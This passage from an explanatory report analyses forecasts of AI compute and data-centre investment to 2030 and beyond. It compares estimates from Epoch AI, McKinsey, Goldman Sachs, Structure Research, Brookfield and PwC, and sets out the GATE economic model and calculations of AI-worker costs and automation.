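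Europe 2031 expects growth to slow to 1.25-fold, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. Europe 2031 assumes that there will be about 700 machines by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI capacity from 2026 onwards. The forecast needs about 340 GW of new capacity, or roughly 40 per cent of that. The machines could therefore support the forecast, but the calculation doesn't explain why growth should slow to exactly 1.25-fold. That rate also depends on Europe 2031's judgement about memory, chip packaging and demand for other kinds of chip.

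Growth is likely to slow for financial reasons even without a shortage of machines. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that each dollar still buys roughly the same number of watts, because computing per watt and computing per dollar have improved at similar rates. Spending therefore has to grow almost as fast as power. The table starts from 30 GW at the end of 2025 and assumes a constant cost of $40 billion per GW.

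| Annual growth in power | Where the rate comes from | Capacity at end of 2030 | Cost of capacity added in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27-fold | Needed to reach the EPRI study's 100 GW | 100 GW | $0.8tn |
| 1.6-fold | Growth in AI energy demand in *AI in 2030* | 315 GW | $4.7tn |
| 1.8-fold | Chip sales growing 2.5-fold, efficiency 1.4-fold | 570 GW | $10tn |
| 2.2-fold | Europe 2031's figure for current growth | 1,550 GW | $34tn |

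The projection in the last row would cost close to a third of today's world output, so growth in power will almost certainly fall below its current rate before 2030. Europe 2031 forecasts an increase from 300 GW to 373 GW in a year, which would cost about $3 trillion, roughly four times what the four largest spenders plan to spend in 2026.

### Which input is most likely to break

The trend in training compute has lasted since 2010, through several changes in how developers build models. According to Epoch AI, a forecaster who extended the trend in 2020 could have predicted the compute used in the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. Short-term projections of spending have also been accurate. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected hyperscaler capex of $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and by its measure the companies spent $156.1 billion. If the spending trend continues,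 they would spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

This record is a good reason to expect rapid growth for another year or two, especially since companies have already ordered much of the equipment, but it is a weaker guide to 2030. For most of the time since 2010, the largest cluster cost so little compared with its owner's income that spending on it could triple without straining the company. In June Epoch AI projected that the combined capex of five hyperscalers would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth at the old rate would require much higher AI revenue or a lot of outside money.

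Spending is therefore the input most likely to depart from its past trend, and it also affects the projections most. The scenarios for the largest cluster differ 33-fold in cost, while Epoch AI's uncertainty about hardware efficiency and run length spans only a factor of three to ten. The limit on run length also makes growth in compute depend more on spending. If runs stopped getting longer and computing per dollar kept improving 1.3-fold a year, spending would have to grow 3.5-fold a year to keep training compute growing 4.6-fold a year.

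Computing per dollar could also grow more slowly than it has in the past. Developers have made chips faster partly by using less precise numbers, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Higher memory prices slow that growth too in the short run. If they account for a third of the 75 per cent rise in capex in 2026, the amount of equipment companies buy is growing by only about 50 per cent.

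Epoch AI argues that revenue could justify the spending, because the leading labs' sales were growing about threefold a year and at that rate would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Anthropic's sales have grown much faster in 2026. But sales growth is not independent support for the forecast, because it depends on more compute and better models, which depend on the spending. If customers lost interest, growth in both sales and spending would probably falter. If AI instead began to automate a large share of office work, or of AI research itself, investors might spend far more than the trend implies.

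### Why slower growth would not stop progress

Epoch AI sees no reason to expect AI progress to hit a "wall" if growth in frontier compute slows around 2029. Even if annual spending stopped growing, companies would keep adding new, better chips to those they already had.

Suppose the world's compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so that the latest year's purchases make up 60 per cent of the stock. Suppose also that spending then stays flat for three years while computing per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year. If no chips retire, purchases in those years add 78, 101 and 132 per cent of the original stock. The world would then have about 4.1 times as much compute as at the start, compared with nearly 16 times on the old trend. Growth would have slowed severely, but the labs would still have several times more compute for training and for customers.

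Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, with estimates ranging from 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the reduction is threefold and training compute grows 4.6-fold, the combined effect is about 14-fold a year. If growth in compute fell to 1.5-fold, the combined effect would be 4.5-fold, about as much as growth in compute alone has contributed in the past. The price of using AI is also falling, by a factor of 13 a year according to an estimate Epoch AI published in September 2026.

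A long slowdown in compute growth could also slow improvements in methods, because researchers test new ideas by running experiments on large clusters. Epoch AI notes some evidence that new methods depend on growing compute. It expects a compute shortage to raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon.

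## Estimates of spending to 2030 by consultants, banks and market researchers

Most of the dollar totals that newspapers quote for the AI buildout come from consultants, banks and market researchers. Their estimates for the years to about 2030 run from $3 trillion to nearly $8 trillion. Most start from a market forecast, such as how much companies will use AI or how many chips Nvidia will sell, and multiply it by the cost of chips, buildings and power. Few start from past growth in compute.

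### McKinsey's route from AI use to gigawatts

The best-known estimate, from McKinsey's *The cost of compute* (April 2025), is that data centres would need $6.7 trillion of investment by 2030, with $5.2 trillion for AI and $1.5 trillion for ordinary computing. It is based on a forecast of capacity in McKinsey's *Data center demands*, in which total demand rises from 82 GW in 2025 to 219 GW in 2030. Demand for AI rises from 44 GW to 156 GW over the same period, reaching about 70 per cent of the total.

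The UK's technology ministry, DSIT, gives the fullest account of the method in its *Compute evidence annex* (2025), which describes a British version of the model that McKinsey built for the ministry. McKinsey began with businesses, estimating how much work AI could automate in each industry, how many firms would adopt it and how much computing each type of task would take. From these estimates it calculated firms' spending on generative AI, then divided that by the operating cost of a watt of computing capacity to get the power demand. The annex puts that cost at about £9.50 in London, so £950 million of spending would mean 100 MW of demand.

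McKinsey estimated consumer demand by multiplying the number of chatbot exchanges a person has each day by the computing each exchange needs. For training, it projected the known costs of labs such as OpenAI at past growth rates and converted them to power in the same way.

The last step makes the forecast partly dependent on the chip industry. McKinsey took worldwide demand for AI servers from data that drew on forecasts of Nvidia's chip shipments, and classed the demand not accounted for by generative AI as "other accelerated" computing. If McKinsey calculated this category by subtracting generative AI from the total, a higher estimate of chatbot use would shrink the category without changing the total. McKinsey also lists Nvidia's reports to investors among the sources for its worldwide figures.

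### From gigawatts to dollars

The table breaks down the cost of each of McKinsey's three scenarios, using its exhibit as reproduced in MUFG's *AI Capex Demands Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025).

| Scenario | New AI capacity, 2025–2030 | Data-centre infrastructure | Computing equipment | Power supply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 78 GW | $1.0tn | $2.6tn | $0.2tn | $3.7tn |
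| Base | 125 GW | $1.6tn | $3.3tn | $0.3tn | $5.2tn |
| Accelerated | 205 GW | $2.6tn | $4.7tn | $0.6tn | $7.9tn |

Infrastructure costs about $13 billion per new gigawatt in every McKinsey scenario. Equipment costs $33 billion per new gigawatt in the constrained scenario and $23 billion in the accelerated one. The difference is probably due to McKinsey's assumption that owners replace their AI accelerators every four years. Replacing existing chips costs the same however much new capacity companies add, so a smaller buildout spreads that cost over fewer gigawatts.

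McKinsey's base case also assumes that demand for AI will rise as models become more efficient. Shortly before McKinsey made its estimate, the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cut the cost of inference about 36-fold compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. If use stayed the same, a saving like that would remove most of the need for new inference capacity, but McKinsey judged that more experimentation and training would probably offset such gains.

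That base case of $5.2 trillion now looks low. The four largest spenders alone will have spent more than $1.1 trillion in 2025 and 2026. That leaves about $4.1 trillion for 2027 to 2030, or about $1 trillion a year, which is roughly what the whole world is spending in 2026. Spending would have to stop growing now for the total to be only $5.2 trillion.

### McKinsey's 2026 update

In July 2026 McKinsey published new figures for the United States, in gigawatts only. Its *Powering AI* forecasts that American data centres of all kinds will need 121 GW of IT power by 2030, with demand growing by 27 per cent a year. An earlier McKinsey estimate was 80 GW, according to Latitude Media's *Europe is squarely in its AI load growth era*. The new figure is about 50 per cent higher, if both measure power in the same way.

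In the update, McKinsey also expects 84 GW of the IT power to be new, and estimates that this new capacity will need about 120 GW of electricity supply, which is easy to confuse with the earlier figure of about 120 GW. At the $38–48 billion per GW of IT power found earlier, 84 GW would cost $3.2–4.0 trillion if all of it were for AI. That would be for one country, compared with $5.2 trillion for the world in the 2025 estimate.

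McKinsey considers overbuilding unlikely because data-centre owners increasingly sign up customers before they invest, the hyperscalers have strong cash flow, and 39 per cent of companies in its survey report a measurable effect of AI on operating profit. The cash-flow argument has since weakened, because the four largest spenders' free cash flow has fallen steeply.

It also warns against forecasting from requests to connect to the electricity grid, since developers file several requests for one project to see which gets power first. Requests add up to nine times the new demand that McKinsey expects by 2030, and even the contracted and most likely projects add up to twice that demand. When the utility AEP Ohio introduced a special tariff for large users, its queue shrank from 30 GW to 5.6 GW. Yet McKinsey bases its confidence in its own 2030 figure on announced projects, secured places in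 those queues and companies' spending plans, so the forecast is partly based on the companies' own plans.

### Goldman Sachs's route from chip sales to buildings

Lee and Greenbaum at Goldman Sachs start from chip sales instead of AI use. They assume that Nvidia receives 75 per cent of all spending on AI computing, so they divide Wall Street's forecast of Nvidia's data-centre sales, as of 3 March 2026, by 0.75 to estimate the total. They then apply the prices behind their figure of $40 billion per GW, which are $80,500 for each chip with its share of the server and another $63,000 for the building and power supply for its 3.6 kilowatts. They leave out space in existing buildings, which covers 15 per cent of the need in 2026 and 30 per cent in 2031.

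The estimate puts total investment at $765 billion in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion in 2031, for a total of $7.6 trillion over the six years. These figures imply Nvidia sales of about $340 billion in 2026 and $760 billion in 2031, with a little over two dollars of total investment for each dollar of expected sales. The chips would need about 210 GW over the period, including about 160 GW in new buildings.

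Lee and Greenbaum describe the model as a framework for testing assumptions, not a forecast. Its $765 billion for 2026 is close to the $720–740 billion that the four largest spenders plan, but it is not an independent check on companies' plans. The two figures share much of the same evidence, because analysts forecast Nvidia's sales partly from what its customers say they will spend.

### The assumptions that move Goldman's total

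Lee and Greenbaum consider the chips' useful life the most influential assumption. If companies want to keep 100 GW of IT power running, with $27 billion of equipment per GW, replacing all of it every four years costs $675 billion a year, compared with $450 billion if they replace it every six. Nvidia now releases a new generation every year, and many analysts doubt that chips will last the four to six years that owners assume in their accounts. But older chips such as the A100 and H100 still rent for enough to suggest useful lives of five or six years or more. Lee and Greenbaum acknowledge that these prices may only reflect the current shortage.

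Chip life does not directly change the $7.6 trillion, however, because the sales forecast already fixes the number of chips. Lee and Greenbaum varied the life from three to seven years to test its effect on yearly depreciation. In the model, if chips lasted longer, more of the forecast chips would add to the world's stock and fewer would replace old ones. The total would change only if buyers responded by ordering less than Wall Street expects.

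The total depends partly on the cost of buildings. A traditional cloud data centre cost about $10 million per MW, but new AI sites increasingly cost $15–20 million per MW because they pack in more power and need liquid cooling. Lee and Greenbaum test a range from $11 million to $19 million. With 160 GW in new buildings, each extra million dollars per MW adds $160 billion, so using the top or bottom of the range raises or lowers the total by about $640 billion, or 8 per cent. Early obsolescence could add more, as some developers are finding that sites designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the newest chips.

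The effect of cheaper chips depends on whether demand is elastic. Nvidia keeps about 75 per cent of the price of its data-centre chips as gross margin, so its customers have good reason to design their own. If a custom chip did the same work on the same power and cost 40 per cent less, including its server, the equipment cost per chip would fall from $80,500 to $48,300. The building and power supply would still cost $63,000, so the full cost of the installed chip would fall by 22 per cent, from $143,500 to $111,300.

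If buyers need a fixed amount of computing, total spending also falls by 22 per cent. If the lower cost leads them to build 29 per cent more, spending does not fall, and the main change is that Nvidia receives a smaller share of it. Lee and Greenbaum's baseline is closer to this second case, where demand is elastic, which fits recent evidence from Amazon's Bedrock service. They think demand could become less elastic later, as buyers focus more on their margins or get less benefit from additional compute.

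Delay is the fourth assumption, and the hardest to quantify. Slow grid connections, permits and equipment deliveries do not change the price of a chip or a megawatt, so in the base case companies build the same amount later. A six-month slip at the end of 2031 would still push about $800 billion out of the forecast period. In the worse case, enough stalled projects would make investors doubt that revenue will arrive in time, and they would cut their plans. In May, Lee and Greenbaum thought the industry was closer to the base case, though without much margin.

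They also think that the balance between training and inference and the use of on-site power plants, among other factors, hardly affect the total. The claim about power plants is supported by the fact that power supply makes up only 6 per cent of the $143,500. Their claim about memory is less secure. They find that 25 per cent more or less memory per chip makes only a modest difference, and they expect high memory prices to fall as suppliers expand. But Microsoft alone attributed $25 billion of its planned 2026 spending to component prices, so the effect of prices over a year or two is not small.

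### Structure Research's starting figure

Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) combines forecasts for 14 large companies with a count of 38 specialist cloud companies and government-backed operators. It matches the owners of the machines with their users, which should prevent double counting. It forecasts that capacity will grow from 2.3 GW in July 2026 to 150 GW in 2030, a 66-fold increase.

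The starting figure cannot cover all the AI capacity in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about 3.3 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated the world total at 30 GW. Figures from other market researchers together suggest a similar total of some 26 GW. Gartner (2026) put the power demand of all data centres at 104 GW in 2025, and JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* estimates that AI made up about a quarter of their workloads.

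So the 2.3 GW must leave out more than 90 per cent of the total. It probably excludes AI chips in the hyperscalers' general cloud sites, which hold much of the world's AI compute. That may not explain the whole gap, since SpaceX's Colossus 2, a site built only for AI, already had nearly 1 GW of IT power in June. The figure may also describe an earlier year or count only some kinds of owner.

Growth from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to 150 GW would be fivefold, or about 1.4-fold a year. The 66-fold increase is therefore mostly due to the narrow definition used for the starting figure. If the 150 GW uses the same definition, the world's total in 2030 would be well above 150 GW.

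If it covers everything, it is close to McKinsey's 156 GW. Adding the capacity of the new buildings in Goldman's model up to the end of 2030 to the 30 GW that existed before 2026 gives about 160 GW. All three are about half the 300 GW implied by Europe 2031's forecast, even though Europe 2031 expects growth to slow sharply.

### Longer horizons

In *Building the Backbone of AI* (2025), Brookfield, a Canadian firm that invests in data centres and power plants, forecasts more than $7 trillion of spending over ten years: $4 trillion on computing equipment, $2 trillion on data centres, $0.5 trillion on power and $0.5 trillion on related businesses, including chip and robot factories. This spending would increase AI capacity from 7 GW in 2024 to 82 GW in 2034.

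Brookfield's forecast works out to over $90 billion per new gigawatt, more than twice the usual cost. Equipment alone comes to $53 billion per gigawatt, about enough to buy it twice, which is plausible over a decade if owners replace most of their chips once. The capacity forecast now looks too low. Brookfield expected about 15 GW at the end of 2025, half of Epoch AI's estimate, and the world may already have more than half of the capacity Brookfield expected for 2034.

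The accounting and consulting firm PwC projects $31.6 trillion of investment by 2050, within a range of $22 trillion to nearly $50 trillion, according to Fox Business' *AI infrastructure investment projected to top $31T by 2050*. This is the largest total of all the estimates, but yearly investment grows slowly, from about $800 billion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2050, or 3.4 per cent a year. If growth were steady, yearly investment would pass $1.6 trillion around 2046, 15 years later than in Goldman's model, and investment from 2026 to 2030 would total only about $4.3 trillion.

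### Similar numbers, different scopes

Two estimates of $1.7 trillion are easy to confuse because they cover different spending. In *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs*, McKinsey forecasts that the world will spend a cumulative total of over $1.7 trillion on data centres by 2030, excluding computing equipment. The market researcher Dell'Oro also forecasts $1.7 trillion, but for a single year and including the equipment, according to Business Journal Daily's *AI boom will drive data center capital expenditures to $1.7T by 2030*.

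JLL, a property company, expects spending of up to $3 trillion by 2030 for about 100 GW of new capacity, or $30 billion per GW. This is less than for AI sites alone because JLL includes ordinary data centres. JPMorgan expects a total of $5.5 trillion by 2030, up $400 billion from its November 2025 estimate, with borrowing covering $4.1 trillion, according to TechNews' *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元* (2026). The consultancy Bain puts annual spending at up to $1.5 trillion by 2031, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026), which is close to Goldman's single-year figure of $1.6 trillion.

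Many of these estimates draw on the same order books, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Nvidia bases its outlook on its customers' orders, analysts turn that outlook into sales forecasts, and consultants and banks turn the forecasts into required investment. If a company then cites the required investment to justify a larger order, that order feeds into the next round of estimates. If the hyperscalers cut their orders, most of these estimates would fall.

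Most of the forecasters also gain from a large buildout. Banks earn fees for arranging the loans, consultants advise the builders, JLL handles data-centre property and Structure Research sells its full report. Brookfield has agreed to invest €20 billion in French AI infrastructure and up to $10 billion in Sweden.

These interests have not consistently led to overestimates, since Brookfield's and McKinsey's 2025 estimates both now look too low. The interests may have more influence on how forecasters judge the risk of building too much, which Brookfield and McKinsey both play down. By contrast, *The gigawatt bubble*, from PwC's strategy consultancy Strategy&, asks whether the real danger is "massive overbuild and stranded assets".

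| Estimate | Date | Scope | Amount | Period | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | April 2025 | World, AI data centres and their power | $5.2tn ($3.7–7.9tn) for 125 GW of new capacity | 2025–2030 | Efficiency gains do not reduce demand |
| Brookfield | August 2025 | World, AI infrastructure, including some factories | Over $7tn; 82 GW in total by 2034 | Ten years | Cheaper AI leads to more use |
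| JLL | January 2026 | World, all data centres | Up to $3tn for about 100 GW of new capacity | 2026–2030 | Capacity grows 14% a year |
| Lee and Greenbaum | May 2026 | World, AI chips, buildings and power | $7.6tn | 2026–2031 | Nvidia's sales match Wall Street's forecasts |
| JPMorgan, in TechNews | June 2026 | World, AI and data centres | $5.5tn | To 2030 | Borrowing covers about $4.1tn |
| Structure Research | July 2026 | World, AI-focused data centres | 150 GW in total | By 2030 | Forecasts for each operator hold |
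| McKinsey | July 2026 | United States, all data centres | 121 GW of IT power in total | By 2030 | Announced projects and spending plans go ahead |
| PwC, in Fox Business | September 2026 | World, AI infrastructure | $31.6tn ($22tn to nearly $50tn) | To 2050 | Yearly spending grows slowly from $0.8tn to $1.8tn |

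## Economic models in which today's investment is small

Forecasts based on order books and chip sales estimate what companies will buy. Some economic models instead calculate how much the world should invest, and they give much larger figures. One of the most detailed is GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI released in March 2025. In its default run, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 25 times what the world is spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

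### How compute pays for more compute

*GATE* (2025) models a loop in which investment buys compute, compute allows AI to do more of the tasks that people do now, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. The paper gives equations for each step.

The first step converts money into effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If researchers halve the arithmetic a job requires, every FLOP counts as two. Better algorithms raise the effective compute of all the chips already running, while better chip designs improve only new purchases.

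Effective compute then determines what AI can do. GATE ranks every task in the economy by the training compute that AI needs to perform it. AI can do 10 per cent of tasks at the start. Automation spreads well beyond that once the largest training run reaches about 10³⁰·⁵ effective FLOP, roughly 60,000 times the largest run at the start of 2025. At 10³⁶·⁵, AI can do everything. These thresholds are very uncertain, and the paper allows a range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹ for full automation. Extra inference can also make up for too little training. With the default settings:

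ability = training compute × √(extra inference per task)

The model caps the extra inference at a factor of 100,000, so it can substitute for up to 316 times as much training.

The compute left over for inference runs AI workers:

AI workers on a task = inference compute for that task ÷ compute one worker needs

The compute per worker rises from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest tasks, such as reading printed characters, to 10²⁴ for the hardest, a figure based on estimates of the human brain. By the paper's figures, an H100 performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, so each worker on the hardest tasks needs about 33 chips. But because the requirement grows exponentially with difficulty, a worker needs less than one chip for 83 per cent of tasks. This is a large part of why AI labour is so cheap in the model.

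GATE calculates output from human workers, AI workers, buildings and machines. An imaginary planner then divides that output between consumption, compute, research and other investment to maximise household consumption over time. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much automation each amount of compute will bring.

### Where the $25 trillion comes from

Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, according to Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*. If AI will eventually do most of that work, even a short delay is expensive. Suppose full automation is worth $50 trillion a year. An extra $25 trillion of investment would then pay for itself by bringing full automation forward by six months. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that AI will ever be able to do all work, the same investment would have to bring it forward by five years. (This simple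 sum ignores interest, and who receives the money.)

The $25 trillion is 24 per cent of world output. In its post launching the model, Epoch AI gave a lower figure for the default run, nearly $20 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho found that optimal investment in the model barely changes if developers capture only a small part of the benefits of their research. If investors also see a 50 per cent chance that AI can never do more than 30 per cent of tasks, optimal investment falls to about 15 per cent of world output, or roughly $16 trillion.

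GATE assumes that costs rise steeply when companies expand compute faster than the supply chain can easily manage, so 25 times today's spending would buy far less than 25 times as many chips.

Epoch AI's documentation for GATE states that the model's results are not the institute's forecasts, and the launch post calls the default level of investment unrealistic. In the same run, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. GATE leaves out competition between companies, the supply of training data and the robots that AI would need for physical work. It also leaves out technical progress outside AI, and including that would make growth even faster.

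Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain why actual investment is so much lower. They suggest that investors may fear future regulation or taxes, may not know what robots will cost, or may be following one another. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls the $25 trillion figure dubious. It argues that investors will prefer to expand compute tenfold, see what that earns and then decide again, because a thousandfold expansion could be a waste. When Sam Altman sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

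Investing in stages delays the gains somewhat if AI succeeds and saves most of the money if it fails. GATE's default planner learns nothing by waiting, so waiting has no benefit in the model. Potlogea and Ho still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do. The result is better evidence of how much automation would be worth than of how much to spend in any one year.

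### An illustration with 100 million AI workers

A simpler calculation shows which inputs matter most. Suppose companies want 100 million AI workers, and each needs one H100e running all year to do as much work as a full-time employee paid $50 an hour for 2,000 hours.

compute = 100 million workers × 1 H100e = 100 million H100e

That is about three times the compute likely to be running at the end of 2026. With current Nvidia chips, it would need about 83 GW of IT power, or 100 GW of facility power, and cost roughly $4 trillion to build. Owning and running it would cost $0.7 trillion a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion per GW of IT power. Employees would earn $10 trillion for the same work. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time by a factor of ten.

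| | Compute | Facility power | Cost to build | Yearly cost of owning and running | Yearly wages for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100m H100e | 100 GW | $4tn | $0.7tn | $10tn |
| 0.1 H100e per worker | 10m | 10 GW | $0.4tn | $0.07tn | $10tn |
| 10 H100e per worker | 1bn | 1,000 GW | $40tn | $7tn | $10tn |
| 10 million workers | 10m | 10 GW | $0.4tn | $0.07tn | $1tn |
| 1 billion workers | 1bn | 1,000 GW | $40tn | $7tn | $100tn |
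| $5 an hour | 100m | 100 GW | $4tn | $0.7tn | $1tn |
| $500 an hour | 100m | 100 GW | $4tn | $0.7tn | $100tn |

The wage limits what an employer would pay for compute, though it does not change the compute required. An H100e costs about $7,000 a year to own and run, so at $50 an hour an AI worker is cheaper than a person if it needs fewer than 14 H100e. That wage is unrealistic for the case with a billion workers, because it implies $100 trillion a year in wages, twice what all the world's workers earn. At the world average wage of about $7 an hour, the limit is two H100e per AI worker.

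Estimates of the compute needed per digital worker vary widely. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in 2025 that the 480,000 H100e OpenAI used for inference could do the work of 7 million people on tasks that AI could already perform. That is 0.07 H100e per worker, but the 90 per cent range for the number of workers is 400,000 to 300 million.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so GPT-5's output matched that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed 0.8 to 8 million tokens to complete programming tasks that would take a person a day, which lowers the equivalent to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Combining the two methods gives an estimate of 7 million. A third method divides OpenAI's compute by an estimate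 of the human brain's compute, and gives 100,000 workers, or about 5 H100-equivalents each.

The blogger Casey Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that an hour of expert work takes half an hour on an H100, so one full-time worker is equivalent to 0.11 H100e running all year. At Epoch AI's figure of 0.07 H100e per worker, 100 million AI workers would need about a fifth of the compute now running. At GATE's assumption of 33 chips per worker for the hardest tasks, they would need nearly a hundred times the compute now running. According to the essay *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference*, the number of tokens needed for a unit of useful work is poorly measured.

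The case for a far larger buildout also depends on the assumptions that more compute still makes models more capable, that agents need much more inference per task, that AI can replace workers, that demand is elastic, and that AI speeds up its own development.

### Whether more compute still buys more ability

AI's abilities have improved faster as compute has grown. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

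OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the newsletter Latent Space calls the first Stargate model, scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. These scores leave little room for either test to measure further improvement.

These results support the assumption, though they cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. GATE does not require this separation because it counts both as effective compute. The distinction matters for data centres because a better training method can be used on existing chips at little cost.

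### How much inference agents use

Agents use more inference mainly because people give them longer jobs and run several at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1 per cent of daily users inside the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to two and a half agents running around the clock for each person. These users work for the company that owns the product, so customers who pay for every token will probably use less.

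The most capable models can also be very expensive to use. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about four cents, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

The cost of any given task, however, falls quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance drops 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model does better than its predecessor on a test of computer use while taking about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. Meta expects its personal agent, Muse, to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to Platformonomics. Total inference will therefore keep rising only if users keep finding longer or harder jobs for AI. So far they have, but the compute a job takes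 in 2026 is a poor guide to what it will take in 2030.

### Whether AI replaces workers or assists them

The evidence is weakest for the assumption that AI can take over whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects from freelance websites. The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of them to a professional standard in late 2025, and the figure was still below 5 per cent in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. Fable 5, the best model in The Decoder's report on AA-Briefcase, fully solved only 3 per cent of its tasks.

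Those results predate the newest models, but newer tests gave similar results. In October, Epoch AI's Kelly Hong found that leading models reliably handled well-defined tasks at the institute but failed at more open-ended ones. In November, Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks there, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Models may be further ahead in programming, since Latent Space considers GPT-6 Astra a fully capable engineer after using it heavily.

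Assistance can still justify a lot of compute. If AI doubles what an employee produces, it adds as much as one extra worker, and an employer could rationally pay for it on that basis. Some teams already spend more on compute than on staff. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia, says that this is true of his own team, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees*. (Catanzaro leads research on deep learning, which uses much more compute than most work.)

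But if every AI system needs a person to direct it, the number of people limits how much AI a company can use. GATE's explosive growth comes from removing that limit, because chip factories can increase the supply of AI workers much faster than the human population grows.

### Elastic demand and cheaper algorithms

Better algorithms, like cheaper chips, reduce total spending unless demand is elastic. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that they are likely to increase spending, because they make larger training runs more rewarding and because cheaper AI can replace other things that companies pay for, especially labour. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly, so efficiency has not stopped the growth so far, though this does not prove that efficiency caused it.

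Ordinary computing is a less encouraging precedent. Spending on computing equipment rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1 per cent in 2000 as computers became vastly cheaper. The share then fell, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market became saturated, since a second phone is of little use to someone who already has one.

Demand for AI could level off, as it did for computers, if AI remains mostly a tool that everyone already has. It could keep growing if AI replaces labour, because wages make up about 60 per cent of US GDP. Investment in computing was 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026, so matching the wage bill would mean a 43-fold increase.

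Chip rental prices offer a way to test which is happening. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that if an AI as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100e, that chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current short-term price. Millions of extra engineers might make each one less valuable. Patel replies that skilled immigration does not generally lower wages in the long run, but concedes that such a large and sudden increase might be different.

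Patel reports that short-term rental prices for chips have risen by more than 40 per cent since February. The rise is a sign of strong demand, but it is far less than a 15-fold increase, so chips are not yet priced as if each could replace an engineer.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

If AI could do AI research, compute could be used to improve AI models and chips, which would make later compute more useful. GATE models this effect conservatively. In the model, a tenfold increase in research spending makes chips and algorithms improve only 38 per cent faster, partly because extra money does not buy proportionally more research labour.

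The result could be very different if AI systems did the research themselves. The studies behind GATE suggest that each doubling of research labour eventually produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so at any figure above 1 the process could keep accelerating without new chips. GATE's own figure, which measures research in money instead of labour, is 0.44, too low for this to happen. Even 1.25 is only a little above 1, and the calculation leaves out the chips that research needs for experiments.

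Evidence from OpenAI suggests large but diminishing gains. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz's summary of a company report, a 40-fold increase in compute spending produced three times as many hours of work. At that rate, ten times as much compute would roughly double the work. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help, and OpenAI did not expect overall progress to rise as fast as its productivity figures.

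Labs may still find such gains worth the price. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an interview that labs were moving compute from serving customers to research. Faster research could therefore raise demand for compute well before AI replaces researchers.

### Tasks that resist automation

Many economists think that the tasks AI cannot do will hold back growth. If software becomes almost free but construction does not, construction will soon limit the output of a company that needs both. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

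GATE includes this effect. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a share *f* of tasks, while the stock of buildings and machines stays the same. Under GATE's default settings, output is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*) if the people who did those tasks stop working, or by 1/(1 − *f*)¹·⁶⁵ if they spread evenly over the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers stop working | Output if they move to other tasks |
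|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 33% | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 45 times |

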